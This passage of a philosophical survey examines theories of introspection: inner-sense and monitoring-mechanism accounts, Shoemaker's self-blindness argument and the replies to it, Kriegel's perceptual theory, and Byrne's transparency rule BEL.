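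Weisberg considers several replies on behalf of higher-order theories in general. One is that the brain has many connections from higher areas back to lower ones, so a higher-order state may die out without feedback from its target. That might make the empty case rare or even impossible in practice, but it would not explain what determines the character of an experience when both states are present.

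Weisberg prefers to accept the odd result. Macbeth is in some sense aware of a dagger that isn't there, and the woman could be aware of a red experience in the same sense. She would not notice anything wrong, because she has no other direct way to check. People can test what they see by touching it, but they have no second inner sense to test the first.

Rosenthal thinks real cases support this view. In change blindness, people fail to notice an obvious change in something they are looking at. They remain aware of seeing the object as it was, even when there is evidence that their visual system has registered the new version. He regards a missing target as a special case of the same sort of error. Hakwan Lau and Richard Brown make a similar argument about Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost some of their sight have vivid visual hallucinations. They suggest that the higher-order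 state alone may account for some of these hallucinations. Weisberg acknowledges that opponents interpret such evidence differently.

These replies may save the view that consciousness depends on higher-order states, but they help Lycan less. If a scan that detects nothing can produce the same experience as one that works, then detection does not determine how things feel.

Scott Sturgeon raised a related difficulty about malfunction. Our eyes sometimes mislead us, so an inner sense presumably could too. Someone looking at a tomato might then have a percept of red that the scanner registers as orange. She would be inclined to say, without further reasoning, "It's red, but it seems orange to me." Nobody appears to be in this position. An inner-sense theorist could say that the scanner is very reliable, but would then have to explain why it works so much better than the other senses.

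Peter Carruthers objected that the scanner would be excessively complex. Because it could not detect an experience as such, it would have to detect physical events in the brain and build from them a second representation as detailed as the original, which would make it almost as sophisticated as the visual system. Such a scanner would need an evolutionary explanation, and the most plausible suggestion is that it helped our ancestors understand and manipulate one another. The objection is weaker if people take in less at a glance than they think, as Weisberg argues.

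Lycan himself gave up the inner perception theory in 2014, in work with Wesley Sauret. He now thinks that attention to a first-order state is enough to make it conscious, and he sees little reason to believe that the attention mechanism represents the state.

### Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism

Lycan's examples are mostly experiences, but in *Mindreading* (2003) Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a mechanism for detecting attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. They picture the mind as containing a metaphorical "belief box" and "desire box". A representation is in the belief box if it functions as a belief, for example by guiding inferences and plans.

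The woman at the sink believes that her landlord will make excuses. To find out that she believes it, she needs only a device that the authors call the Monitoring Mechanism:

1. Her belief box contains the representation "The landlord will make excuses".
2. The mechanism copies it.
3. It adds a prefix to the copy, giving "I believe that the landlord will make excuses".
4. It puts the result back in her belief box.

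She also wants the boiler to work by Friday, so her desire box contains "The boiler works by Friday". The mechanism copies this, adds "I desire that", and puts the result in her *belief* box, because it is a belief about what she wants. The original stays in the desire box and still makes her reach for the phone.

Nichols and Stich say in a passage reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare that their mechanism "would be trivial to implement". They think the same mechanism, or a separate one working in parallel, could also handle intentions and imaginings. They propose something similar but more complicated for perceptions, and leave out the details.

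Because the mechanism copies the woman's belief without interpreting it, it is unlikely to distort what she believes. But it could fail to run, leaving her with a belief she doesn't know about, or it could attach the wrong prefix and record a desire as a belief.

Other mistakes would come from outside the mechanism. Nichols and Stich hold that people also work out their own mental states using the theories they apply to other people, and that this method sometimes complements the monitor and sometimes competes with it. They cite clinical evidence that the two methods are separate. Kate, whose therapist persuaded her that she distrusts her mother, might have "I distrust my mother" in her belief box even though the monitor, if it ran, would produce the opposite belief. The copying procedure does not determine which belief she would end up with.

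The mechanism must also run only selectively, because its output goes into the belief box, where it can be copied again. If it copied everything in the box, the woman would soon believe that she believes that she believes that her landlord will make excuses.

### Goldman's objection and his alternative

Alvin Goldman objected in 2006 that this account leaves out the hard part, which is how the mechanism identifies the attitude. The woman might believe that the boiler will work by Friday, want it to, or merely imagine it. The content is the same each time, so the mechanism cannot select the right prefix just by copying the content.

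On the theory of mind that Nichols and Stich assume, a state is a belief because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. These are facts about what would happen in various circumstances, and Goldman argues that a simple mechanism could not detect them from the state at one moment. This difficulty is easy to miss when the attitudes are drawn in separate boxes.

A further problem is explaining how people know the strength of their beliefs and desires. The woman may be nearly certain that her landlord will make excuses, or only suspect it. She may be desperate for a working boiler, or want one only mildly. People can usually report such differences, but the copied sentence would be the same in either case.

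Nichols and Stich could reply that a mechanism doesn't need to detect what makes something a belief. A vending machine identifies pound coins by size and weight, although a disc of metal is a pound coin only because the mint issued it. Beliefs and desires might likewise differ in some way that the brain can easily register. Or each kind of state might have a separate monitor that is wired only to it and always adds the same prefix. This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on neuroscientists finding the right marks or the right wiring.

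In Goldman's account, a person attends to one of her mental states and classifies it, much as she might look at an animal and see that it is a dog. He thinks the categories are broad and include belief, happiness and bodily sensation, along with properties such as how confident a belief is. Bodily sensations also have many finer categories.

Classification would not work for content, because a person might believe far too many things to have a category ready for each one. So Goldman borrows something close to the copying step. Classifying her state as a fairly confident belief gives the woman the first part of her judgment about herself, "I am fairly sure that." To complete the judgment, she "redeploys" the content of her belief, using "the landlord will make excuses" again.

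Goldman thinks visual experiences need an extra step because they have a different format from beliefs. For example, the mind must translate a view of a garden before its detail can appear in a judgment.

The parts of this process would go wrong in different ways. A person could misclassify her state, for example by mistaking a strong hope for a belief, and still be right about its content. She might also lose detail in translating a visual experience, so that her judgment was true but much cruder than what she saw. Separating these errors suggests where to look for them, which makes it more informative than a general claim that introspection is fallible.

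Goldman's classifier must also respond to some feature of a mental state, so his own objection about causes and tendencies applies to it unless beliefs and desires have a distinguishing feature it can detect. But his theory does specify which part of the process tells them apart. Jorge Morales has since proposed another model, based on signal detection, in which stronger experiences normally produce stronger and more accurate introspective responses.

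### Many processes instead of one

Goldman thinks introspection involves attention, classification, copying and translation. Christopher Hill and Jesse Prinz think it is even more varied, and that the process depends on what a person is trying to find out.

Hill argues that introspection produces judgments about mental states, not perceptions of them. Reporting an enduring belief, such as whether one trusts one's landlord, may require searching an enormous and disorganised store of memories, while reporting an itch does not. Hill also stresses that attending to an experience can amplify it, enrich it or even create it. Attending to a faint ache, for example, may strengthen it, so a person's report may be accurate about the ache she has now but not about the one she started with. Ordinary observation can also change what is observed, as when someone swills wine around her mouth to taste it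 better.

Prinz distinguishes ways of gaining introspective access as well as its targets. A person may search her experience deliberately or just notice something in it. She may label it in words, or have the non-verbal access that he thinks even monkeys have. He argues that labels are crude because they must pick out types of experience that she can recognise again later. She can know an experience in much finer detail by "pointing" at it with attention, but she cannot express that knowledge or keep it once the experience has gone.

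A believer in inner sense could accept most of this. People have several outer senses, and they might also have several inner detectors, each with its own strengths. Introspection would then have no single level of accuracy, so evidence that people are good at reporting itches would tell us little about how well they report their lasting beliefs.

Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Introspection, What?* (2011), arguing that even a single introspective judgment usually draws on many processes. He compares introspecting to taking in a poster at a psychology conference. A visitor looks at the poster, listens to its author, asks questions, and considers what the author is likely to mean, then forms an impression from all of these rather than through a special faculty for taking in posters.

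He gives the example of looking at a tree through a window and judging that he has a greenish experience of its leaves. He thinks this judgment rests partly on his knowledge that leaves are green and that he isn't colour-blind. To work out whether his experience is blurred at the edges, he fixes his gaze on the right side of the tree and finds that he can't make out the leaves on the left. He also tries crossing his eyes to see double, and when the tree merely swims about, he wonders whether he has crossed them properly.

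In his messier example, about emotion, he asks himself what he feels, notices his pursed lips and tight chest, and pictures a blank page on his screen. He decides he is anxious about a deadline. But he suspects that he began with a vaguer tension, caused partly by too much coffee, which became anxiety about the deadline because he had thought of that explanation. If so, he partly discovered his anxiety and partly caused it by judging that he had it.

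Schwitzgebel concludes that there is no distinct process of pure introspection among these intertwined processes. For him, a judgment is introspective because the person forms it with the aim of being sensitive to her own mental state. He considers Hill and Prinz only half pluralist, because they tend to assign one mechanism to each judgment.

Schwitzgebel's examples show that many things influence these judgments, but they don't quite rule out a detector among them. Knowledge and expectation also influence what people see, but that doesn't mean people lack a visual system. Schwitzgebel says that if a prankster secretly made him colour-blind, he would notice that his experience of the tree was no longer green, so something in the process must respond to more than his background knowledge. He also allows that fear probably has some direct influence on the judgment that one is afraid.

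Schwitzgebel has better evidence in what the psychologist Edward Titchener called the "stimulus error", which is describing the objects that cause an experience instead of the experience itself. Titchener had to warn the people he trained against it repeatedly, and Schwitzgebel often made it when he tried some of the exercises. A person reporting her experience of a series of colours, saying "green", "red", "green again", may find after a while that she is just naming the colours of the objects. Her aim has changed, but nothing else in what she is doing seems to have. If a separate scanner had been producing the earlier reports, we might expect her to notice when she stopped using it.

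## The case against an inner sense, and the replies

Schwitzgebel introspected, noticed what he was doing, and came to doubt that there is a separate scanner. Sydney Shoemaker tried to settle the matter by argument alone. In three lectures published in 1994, he claimed that nothing like perception could explain how people know their own minds.

Shoemaker's *Self-knowledge and "inner sense." Lecture I* (1996) uses "self-knowledge" to mean humdrum knowledge, the kind people express by saying "It itches" or "I'm bored". He understands why philosophers compare this knowledge to sight, since the most satisfying answer to how someone knows something is that she saw it.

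Shoemaker considered two models of perception. In the object-perception model, which is based on sight, we learn facts by perceiving objects, as when a man learns that his glass is empty by looking at it. The broad perceptual model requires only that the facts cause our beliefs about them and would exist whether or not we knew them, so we could learn a fact without perceiving an object.

### No object to look at

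A course handout, Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004), lists eight features that perception has on the object-perception model:

- The perceiver has an organ that she can control, as she can turn her eyes.
- The object appears to her in some way, and this appearance is distinct from the object.
- She learns facts by being aware of the objects involved in them.
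- She gets information that lets her identify an object and recognise it again.
- She perceives how an object is related to other things by perceiving what it is like in itself, such as its shape and colour.
- She can shift her attention from one object to another without changing what she perceives.
- The object causes her perception of it.
- The object exists whether or not she perceives it.

Introspection seems to lack both an organ and an appearance of its own. Shoemaker spent little time on either point and concentrated on what the objects of introspection could be, considering the self, attitudes and sensations in turn.

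The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had already looked for the self and found only particular experiences, never the thing that was having them. He concluded that there is no self apart from such experiences. We can reject that conclusion and still agree that he found no self to observe.

Shoemaker added that people don't have to identify themselves to know what they are feeling. Suppose a man sees a wrongly buttoned coat reflected in a shop window. He could be right about the buttons but wrong about whose coat it is. If he feels bored, however, he can't be right that somebody is bored and wrong that it is him. He does sometimes identify himself by his appearance, perhaps by seeing a reflection wave when he waves, but he doesn't have to identify himself to know that he is waving.

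Attitudes such as beliefs raise a different problem for the inner-sense view. According to content externalism, what a person's belief is about depends partly on her surroundings. A woman's belief that the kettle is full of water is about H2O partly because she has dealt with H2O all her life. If she perceived this belief as she perceives the kettle, she would have to tell what it was about from some feature of the belief itself, and there is no obvious candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the reply that we can recognise a state without identifying the relations that make it what it is, just as a vending machine can detect a pound coin without detecting where it was minted.

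Shoemaker also claimed that nobody becomes aware of a belief and mistakes it for a belief with different content, as we might mistake a neighbour's cat for our own. Another handout, MIT's *The Inner Sense Theory* (2015), suggests that a person might confuse a belief about Utrecht with one about Leiden. It is hard to say whether she would be misidentifying a belief or just holding a false belief about what she believes.

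Sensations fit the object model best. Someone who looks away from a bright lamp may see an orange patch floating on the wall, and the patch seems to be an object in her mind. Shoemaker preferred to say that she has an experience as of something round and orange, and that no such thing exists in her mind or on the wall. He thought that treating the patch as a mental object would commit us to saying that she is also looking at a mental object when she sees a real orange.

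Shoemaker also proposed an experiment. A person holds up both hands and shifts attention from one to the other, then tries to shift attention from their *experience* of one hand to their experience of the other. He expected people to find that they had done the same thing twice. Schwitzgebel had much the same difficulty with Titchener's exercises.

Pains are harder for Shoemaker to explain, since a person can shift her attention from a pain in her knee to one in her elbow without looking at anything. He answers that having a pain is a way of perceiving the condition of the body, so her attention moves between body parts. The Notre Dame handout raises the question of what an itch would be a perception of.

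The object model therefore works badly for the self and for beliefs, and is doubtful for sensations. But this doesn't refute most detection theories. Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism, for example, doesn't require the person to observe an object, recognise it again or move her attention around it. To refute a theory like that, Shoemaker had to attack the broad model.

### George and the rain

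Shoemaker (1996), *Self-knowledge and "inner sense." Lecture II*, rejects two extreme views. On the first, which he calls Cartesian, every mental state reveals itself to the person who has it. On the second, mental states are as independent of our introspective knowledge of them as trees are of our seeing them. The broad perceptual model belongs with the second view, and Armstrong had accepted it when he said that a pain and the awareness of it are distinct.

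Shoemaker agreed that people sometimes fail to notice their own pains, but he denied that an otherwise normal person could lack introspective access to a whole class of mental states, a condition he called self-blindness. A self-blind person would understand what beliefs are and could think about them, but could find out about her own only as other people might, by watching her behaviour or examining her brain.

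His main argument, from a paper of 1988 and the second lecture, concerns a self-blind man called George. It relies on an observation by the philosopher G. E. Moore about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining." The sentence could easily be true, since people fail to believe all sorts of true things, yet it is absurd for anyone to assert it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

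1. If people detect their beliefs by an inner sense, a person could lose this sense and keep his intelligence, his rationality and his concept of belief, just as a blind person does.
2. George would be such a person.
3. Because he is rational, he would see that Moore's sentence is absurd and avoid saying it.
4. He would also see that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it's raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
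5. So nothing he said or did would distinguish him from someone with ordinary self-knowledge.
6. It would be absurd to call such a man self-blind, so self-blindness is impossible and people don't detect their beliefs by an inner sense.

Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, questions the first step. He accepts for the sake of argument that George is impossible, and asks why. The reason may be, as Shoemaker thought, that beliefs are by nature known to the people who have them. But it may instead be that *rational people* by nature have access to their beliefs, in which case a belief and the knowledge of it could still be distinct. Notre Dame's handout offers a comparison: necessarily, any human being who is short-lived by our standards dies before the age of 120, but this is because of what "short-lived" means, not because of what it is to be human. Similarly, George may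 be impossible because of what "rational" means, not because of what it is to be a belief.

Parrott also suggests why rationality would require this access. Suppose a woman notices that she keeps checking her locks and glancing over her shoulder. Her behaviour is good evidence that she believes her neighbourhood is unsafe, but not that it *is* unsafe. A rational person takes her beliefs to rest on reasons for thinking them true. If she knew her beliefs only through her behaviour, she would have to leave open whether she had any such reasons.

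If Parrott is right, the fact that George couldn't exist doesn't rule out an inner sense. But it weakens the comparison with sight, because a person can be perfectly rational without being able to see.

The third step assumes that George could always avoid Moore's sentence without trouble. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, describe a case where he would have trouble. The cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, so George has evidence that it is raining. But he is on his way out without an umbrella, carrying important papers that rain would ruin. If he saw a neighbour do this, he would conclude that she didn't believe it was raining. His evidence therefore seems to support both halves of Moore's sentence, and his puzzlement would reveal that he is self-blind.

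Shoemaker had anticipated this type of case. He replied that George's evidence about his own beliefs must include the fact that he has strong evidence of rain. Someone who has that evidence probably does believe it is raining, and may just have lost his umbrella. Byrne and Paul think this begs the question. To have the wet cat as evidence, George must believe that the cat is wet. So in assuming that George knows he has this evidence, Shoemaker is assuming that a self-blind man knows one of his own beliefs.

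Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George lacks introspective awareness by definition, but he could still know his own beliefs in some other way. Kind thinks that George has third-person evidence that Shoemaker overlooks, and that this evidence can explain why George avoids Moore's sentence. If so, his normal conversation would show at most that he knows what he believes, not that he knows it by introspection, and he could still be self-blind.

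I think this distinction is right, but George may need more than third-person evidence to know what he believes. Smithies, in *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, points out that we can know what we believe even when the belief has had no relevant effect on our behaviour. Suppose someone asks George for the first time whether he believes that Lisbon is west of Madrid. He has never acted on this belief, so he can't infer it from his past behaviour. He can still answer by thinking about the map, as the fourth step says, but that isn't how he would find out what a neighbour believes. So he may have a special way of knowing his own beliefs, though it doesn't seem to be an inner sense.

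Philosophers also disagree about whether Moore's sentence shows anything about self-knowledge. If rationality required people to know their own beliefs, this would explain why the sentence is absurd and would support Shoemaker. In *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, Barnett considers several ways of deriving such a requirement from the paradox and argues that none succeeds. The absurdity has many rival explanations, and some appeal only to the purposes of conversation. If one of those is correct, George could avoid the sentence because he knows how assertion works.

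Shoemaker had another argument, which does not depend on Moore's sentence. Rational people revise their beliefs when they meet new evidence, and he thought they could not rationally remove inconsistencies without knowing what they believed. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), also a seminar handout, gives the objection that people might do this automatically, without being aware of it. The reply is that people also act to resolve an inconsistency, for example by running another experiment, and that these actions make sense only if they know their beliefs conflict. But a scientist could run the experiment because two results conflict, without thinking about her beliefs.

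### From normal behaviour to self-knowledge

Even if George behaves exactly like everyone else, it doesn't follow that he has ordinary self-knowledge. Byrne and Paul suggest that Shoemaker may only have described a way of faking self-knowledge. Shoemaker was not a behaviourist, so he could not say that knowing one's mind is just behaving as if one did. But he did ask, if George is possible, how we could be sure that self-blindness isn't the normal human condition.

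Shoemaker meant this as a sign that something had gone wrong. But *We Are Not All 'Self-Blind'* notes that the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the philosopher Peter Carruthers have proposed that something very close to it is true of people in general. On their view, people work out their own attitudes by the same sort of inference they use on others. Shoemaker's argument requires this view to be absurd, and it isn't, though it may be mistaken.

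Even if the argument so far is right and George knows his own beliefs, it doesn't follow that the rest of us lack an inner sense. Byrne and Paul compare George to people with red-green colour blindness, who use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green". They do it so well that they usually don't realise they are colour-blind until they take a special test. Even if they could pass every test, other people would still have red-green colour vision. George's reasoning might likewise be a backup that rational people have in addition to an inner sense.

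But the backup is a problem for inner sense theory, because if George can manage without an inner sense for beliefs, it is not clear why people would have evolved one. Nichols and Stich can reply that their mechanism is very simple and would save people the trouble of George's reasoning. If this reply works, it takes experiments to find out whether people have the mechanism, and Shoemaker had hoped to settle that question without them.

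### Pain, sight and action

Shoemaker applied the idea of self-blindness to other mental states, and pain is probably his best case. If a self-blind man finds his pain unpleasant, he may fetch aspirin without being able to explain why. Shoemaker doubted that we should then say he finds it unpleasant. If he doesn't mind the pain, though it is still unpleasant, then "his pains hurt, but they don't hurt him", which Shoemaker dismissed as nonsense. If that were possible, our own pastimes might be agonising without our noticing.

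Kimble, in *Inner Sense and the Broad Perceptual Model*, does not find this incoherent. He imagines creatures whose injuries cause painful sensations that make them wince and groan, although they have no inner awareness of being in pain. He also notes that infants and monkeys feel pain without having the concept of pain. Shoemaker could answer that self-blindness concerns only those who have the concept. But the example of infants also supports a less drastic reply. A baby can hate a pain without judging that she is in pain, so we can agree that pain must bother the person who has it and still deny that she must know about it.

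For sight, Shoemaker imagined a woman facing a white wall under red light. She might be built to judge correctly that the wall is white when she knows about the light, without any access to how the wall looks to her. But if she doesn't know about the light, she won't be able to say what colour the wall looks. Shoemaker concluded that she doesn't have visual experiences in the sense we do.

Notre Dame's handout replies that this shows only that we could detect her self-blindness, not that it is impossible. The example also seems to conflict with the case of George. Shoemaker ruled out self-blindness about belief because nobody could detect it, but here he describes a deficit that we could detect and denies that it is self-blindness. Kimble adds that using an experience to make a judgment is different from being aware of having it, so the woman might do the first without the second.

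Finally, Shoemaker imagined someone who carries out a complicated plan while insisting that she has no idea what she is doing. He thought we would say either that her movements weren't intentional or that two agents shared her body. This is plausible if she protests the whole time, but less so if she says only afterwards that she hadn't known what she was doing, which is a fairly ordinary thing to say.

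### Mistakes without a malfunction

Another objection to inner sense concerns error. Tyler Burge uses the term "brute error" for a mistake that involves no carelessness, irrationality or malfunction. A woman with perfect eyesight may mistake a wax apple for a real one because the two look alike. If introspection detects thoughts that are independent of it, it should sometimes produce brute errors too. But it is hard to imagine someone who is thinking clearly, with nothing wrong with her, being mistaken about what she is thinking at that moment.

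*Concepts and Introspection* defends inner sense by arguing that brute errors do occur. It starts from content externalism and a familiar thought experiment about XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is made of something else. Suppose someone moves Bob, without his knowledge, to a place where the lakes contain XYZ. After he has lived there for a while, his word "water" will refer at least partly to XYZ. Nothing is wrong with Bob, but he has acquired a new concept without knowing it.

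In Burge's account of introspection, when Bob judges that he is thinking that water is wet, the thought is itself part of the judgment, so the judgment can't get the thought's content wrong. Bob would therefore know that he was using the new concept, and so that he had it. In the other account, introspection only detects the thought, so Bob can be aware of it but misrepresent what it is about, which seems to fit his situation better.

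I doubt that this establishes a brute error. After the move, Bob's thought is about XYZ. On Burge's account, his judgment about that thought is also about XYZ, so the judgment is true. Bob has missed that his concept has changed, and to notice that he would have to compare it with the one he had before. The inner sense theorist can still say that brute errors are possible and seem strange only because they are rare.

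### Kriegel's different kind of perception

So far both sides have taken perception to be a process with a certain structure. Kriegel's *A New Perceptual Theory of Introspection* argues that we have two concepts of perception. The functional concept defines perception by what it does, which is to respond to things through dedicated organs and affect what we believe. The phenomenological concept defines it by what perceiving is like, as opposed to imagining or remembering. Kriegel sees no good philosophical case that introspection is perception in the functional sense, partly because it has no evident organ, but he argues that it is perception in the phenomenological sense.

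He thinks that all perceptual experiences involve direct awareness and present their objects as existing here and now. Someone may see that a storm is coming by seeing dark clouds, but they must see something directly, without seeing it by way of anything else.

For direct awareness, Kriegel uses an exercise by the researcher Claire Petitmengin. She asked people to spell "elephant" in their heads and then asked questions such as what colour the letters were. Kriegel answered that his were pinkish-white small capitals. Anyone else who wants a justified belief about the colour of those letters needs at least one of six kinds of evidence:

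- what Kriegel says about them
- something else he does, such as scribbling the word in pink crayon
- a change in his body, of the sort that blushing is for embarrassment
- a scan of his brain
- a clue in his surroundings, such as a poster with pinkish-white lettering
- the word of someone who has evidence of one of these kinds

Kriegel needs none of these six sources of information, a list he adapted from Charles Siewert's four kinds of evidence. He concludes that he must have a seventh, and that the best explanation is direct awareness of the experience itself. He doesn't claim to be infallible, and allows that the letters might really have been bluish.

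Kriegel considers one rival explanation, based on the work of Fred Dretske. Perhaps people know about their experiences by attending to the objects of those experiences, as a driver knows how much petrol is in the tank by looking at the gauge. This might work for a laptop on a desk, which exists whether or not anyone sees it. But Kriegel's letters existed only as part of what he was imagining, so he argues that attending to them is the same as attending to a feature of the experience.

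This is a good argument that people have some special source of information about their mental images, but it is less clear that the source must be a perceptual kind of awareness. A mechanism like Nichols and Stich's could take in the image and directly produce the belief "I imagined pinkish letters". The belief would occur to the person without any of the six kinds of evidence, as the winners of horse races occur to Byrne's clairvoyant. Kriegel would reply that introspection isn't like this, but he would be relying on introspection to say so.

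### "Now" and "in me"

In Kriegel's second argument, a man hallucinates a strawberry. A matching strawberry on the other side of the planet would not make his experience correct, and neither would one that had been in front of him an hour ago. The experience is correct only if the strawberry is here now, but he cannot see its being here or its being now, however hard he looks. Kriegel infers that "here" and "now" belong to how the experience represents the strawberry rather than to what it represents, much as belief and desire are different attitudes to the same content.

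Kriegel then applies the same reasoning to introspection. Suppose someone washing the dishes has the impression that he is happy, but he actually resents doing them. His impression would still be wrong if he had been happy at the sink a month ago, or if somebody else were happy now. It is correct only if the happiness is occurring now, and in him. Kriegel argues that the person can't find either of these as a quality by introspecting. For "in me", Kriegel relies on Hume, who found experiences but no self. Kriegel concludes that introspection presents its objects as occurring "now, in me", just as perception presents its objects as here and now.

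Both sides thus draw on Hume's failure to find a self. Shoemaker used it to argue that introspection has no object of the right sort, while Kriegel uses it to argue that the self is built into the way introspection presents things. Kriegel admits that many philosophers reject Hume's claim, and that some believe we do experience the present moment as such. If they are right, his argument about "now" would be weaker.

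Being "in me" also differs from being "here". An experience of a globe in an office seems neither round nor in the office. Kriegel says he would be happy to call introspection "quasi-perceptual", because it still resembles perception more than it resembles memory or imagination.

Unlike Armstrong, Kriegel agrees with Shoemaker that awareness of an experience is not wholly distinct from the experience itself. But he doesn't think this stops introspection from being perception. Naive realists, who are common among British philosophers of perception, hold that when someone sees a tree, the tree is literally part of her experience. Even philosophers who reject this view don't accuse naive realists of denying that perception exists. Kriegel concludes that the connection between perception and its object need not be purely causal.

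This answers only part of Shoemaker's objection. For a naive realist, the experience of a tree depends on the tree, but the tree would still be there if everyone looked away. Shoemaker's point was that mental states are not independent of our knowledge of them in the way that trees are. If Kriegel also gives up that independence, he is departing from naive realism.

Another objection, from Siewert, compares introspection with looking at a poppy in a sunny field. When a cloud passes over, the poppy looks darker, but it doesn't look as though the poppy itself has changed. Siewert argues that in introspection, we never find an experience that appears to stay the same while the way it appears to us changes.

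Kriegel replies that this is a peculiarity of sight. If a foul smell drifts across the field, we stop smelling the poppy. It doesn't smell different while still seeming unchanged. Since smell is a form of perception, perception can't require what Siewert describes. This seems right to me, though it means that introspection is at best like smell rather than sight, which philosophers of inner sense have usually had in mind.

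Kriegel has therefore defended the claim that introspection is like perception, but not the independence of mental states that inner sense theory requires. The theory also survives Shoemaker's arguments, because he did not show that self-blindness is impossible or that its impossibility would rule out a detector. His lasting contribution was to make a detector for *beliefs* look unnecessary, since George can say whether he believes it is raining by thinking about the weather. But George could not use this method to say what colour the letters were when he spelled "elephant" in his head, because he could not work that out from any fact about elephants.

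## Knowing one's mind without observing it

George answers the question about rain by relying on what philosophers call *transparency*, which means that one can answer "Do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true, and so by attending to the world. The standard example comes from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who in 1982 imagined being asked whether he thought there would be a third world war. He would think about armies and alliances, just as he would if asked whether there *will* be a third world war, rather than search his mind for an opinion.

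Evans wrote that he *must* answer in this way, which is too strong. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes Directed Outwards*, point out that someone might correctly reply that she has never thought about it and has no view. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, adds that a person might remember telling a friend that morning that war was close. The interesting claim is that people *can* find out what they believe by thinking about the world, and usually do.

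### From the world to the mind

Evans did not explain how a person gets from "There will be a war" to "I believe that there will be a war". Alex Byrne's answer is that she infers the second from the first, by following a rule he calls BEL:

> If p, believe that you believe that p.

He compares it with the rule "If the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door". As reasoning, BEL looks much worse. A ringing doorbell is good evidence of a visitor, but the number of pebbles on a beach is no evidence that anyone has an opinion about it. Byrne's defence is that BEL produces true conclusions anyway. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, which reviews his 2018 book of that name, gives the reasoning:

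1. To follow BEL, a person must recognise that p.
2. If she recognises that p, she knows it, and if she knows it, she believes it.
3. So when she concludes that she believes that p, she is right.

If p is false, she can't recognise that p, so strictly speaking she has only *tried* to follow the rule. But her conclusion will still be true, because nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it. In his part of Byrne and Boyle, Byrne gives the example of a man who believes he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller said so. His belief is false and unjustified, but if he reasons "I will meet a beautiful stranger, so I believe that I will", his conclusion about himself is true. He could go wrong only by losing the first belief before he reached the second, and the inference is too short for that to matter much.

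BEL would also explain why people know their own beliefs better than other people's, and in a different way. The method doesn't work on anyone else, since "It's raining, so André believes that it's raining" will often be wrong. It requires only the ability to find things out and draw conclusions, which people need anyway, so it doesn't depend on an inner sense.

It is less clear that BEL produces *knowledge*. Consider the inference "Paris is in France, so I am alive." Nobody who draws it can be wrong about being alive, because only living people make inferences, but the location of Paris is not a reason to think that one is alive. Barnett makes a similar objection to BEL in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*. He accepts that BEL is reliable, but denies that this is enough to justify its conclusions. Byrne replies that BEL describes what people already do and is not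 a new method he is recommending. He thinks we should assume it gives them knowledge unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise.

Byrne could instead give up the claim that people infer "I believe that p" from "p". Perhaps they just move from the first to the second without treating the first as a reason for the second. Conlan and colleagues answer that this would require a special mechanism, which Byrne wanted to avoid. Such a mechanism would be hard to distinguish from Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism, which copies "p" and adds "I believe that".

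They also argue that people don't follow BEL. Either the star Proxima Centauri has more than two planets or it doesn't. Whichever is true, BEL requires everyone to believe that they believe it, yet nobody feels at fault for lacking that belief. This argument seems hasty, because nobody breaks the doorbell rule by failing to hear the bell. Conlan and colleagues reply that if BEL covers only what a person has established, she must first know what she has established, which is already knowledge of her own mind. But a person can answer the door in response to the bell without first judging that she has heard it.

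### Beliefs one would not now endorse

The American philosopher Richard Moran draws a different lesson from Evans's example. He thinks when someone asks what we believe, want or intend, we normally consider the matter and make up our minds. We then know our attitude because we have just settled it, not because we detected it. Moran is more interested in people's responsibility for what they believe than in how they get this knowledge. In his view, someone who could report her beliefs only by studying herself would be estranged from them.

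Byrne objects that people's minds are often already made up. If someone asks Byrne whether he believes that Obama was born in Hawaii, he doesn't weigh the evidence. He recalls that Obama was born there and applies BEL to that fact.

Gertler thinks BEL has a related problem, because considering whether p can create a belief that wasn't there before. Suppose someone asks whether you believe that it's raining, and you look out of the window, see rain and say yes. Your answer correctly reports what you believe now, but you may have had no belief about the weather when you heard the question. She compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. If you succeed, you will be right that they are wiggling, but you won't have learned whether they were wiggling before.

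One way to avoid this is to use only evidence you already have. You have probably never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but you can tell that you believe there are none by thinking about what you already know, such as that nobody lives there. Gertler argues that this is no longer looking outward. She imagines a diner who has to look forwards, into a mirror, to watch somebody at the table behind her. Likewise, you are thinking about the moon, but you have to restrict yourself to what is in your own mind. Byrne can probably accept this, since recalling facts about the moon is not the same as detecting a belief about it.

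Beliefs that have outlasted the reasons for them are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a woman has believed for thirty years that her brother stole their mother's ring. When asked about it, she reviews the evidence, concludes that he is innocent, and says she believes this. But the next time he visits, she hides the silver. Conlan and colleagues distinguish judging, which happens at a particular moment, from believing, which is a lasting disposition, and they note that a judgment may not "stick". The woman can use BEL to learn what she has just judged, but to discover the older belief she may have to observe her own behaviour, such as hiding the silver, as another person would.

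Vidal (2019), in *El autoconocimiento de las creencias*, uses a case of self-deception to argue that someone who follows BEL can come to believe that she believes p without coming to believe p. Whether this refutes Byrne depends on whether reaching a conclusion is enough for believing it, at least briefly. Even if it is, we mostly want to know about people's lasting beliefs.

BEL gives the right answer for some irrational beliefs. A man with an obsessive conviction that there will be a third world war will answer yes as soon as he asks himself whether there will be one, and will correctly conclude that he believes it. But as Conlan and colleagues say, he is consulting his opinion rather than the state of the world.

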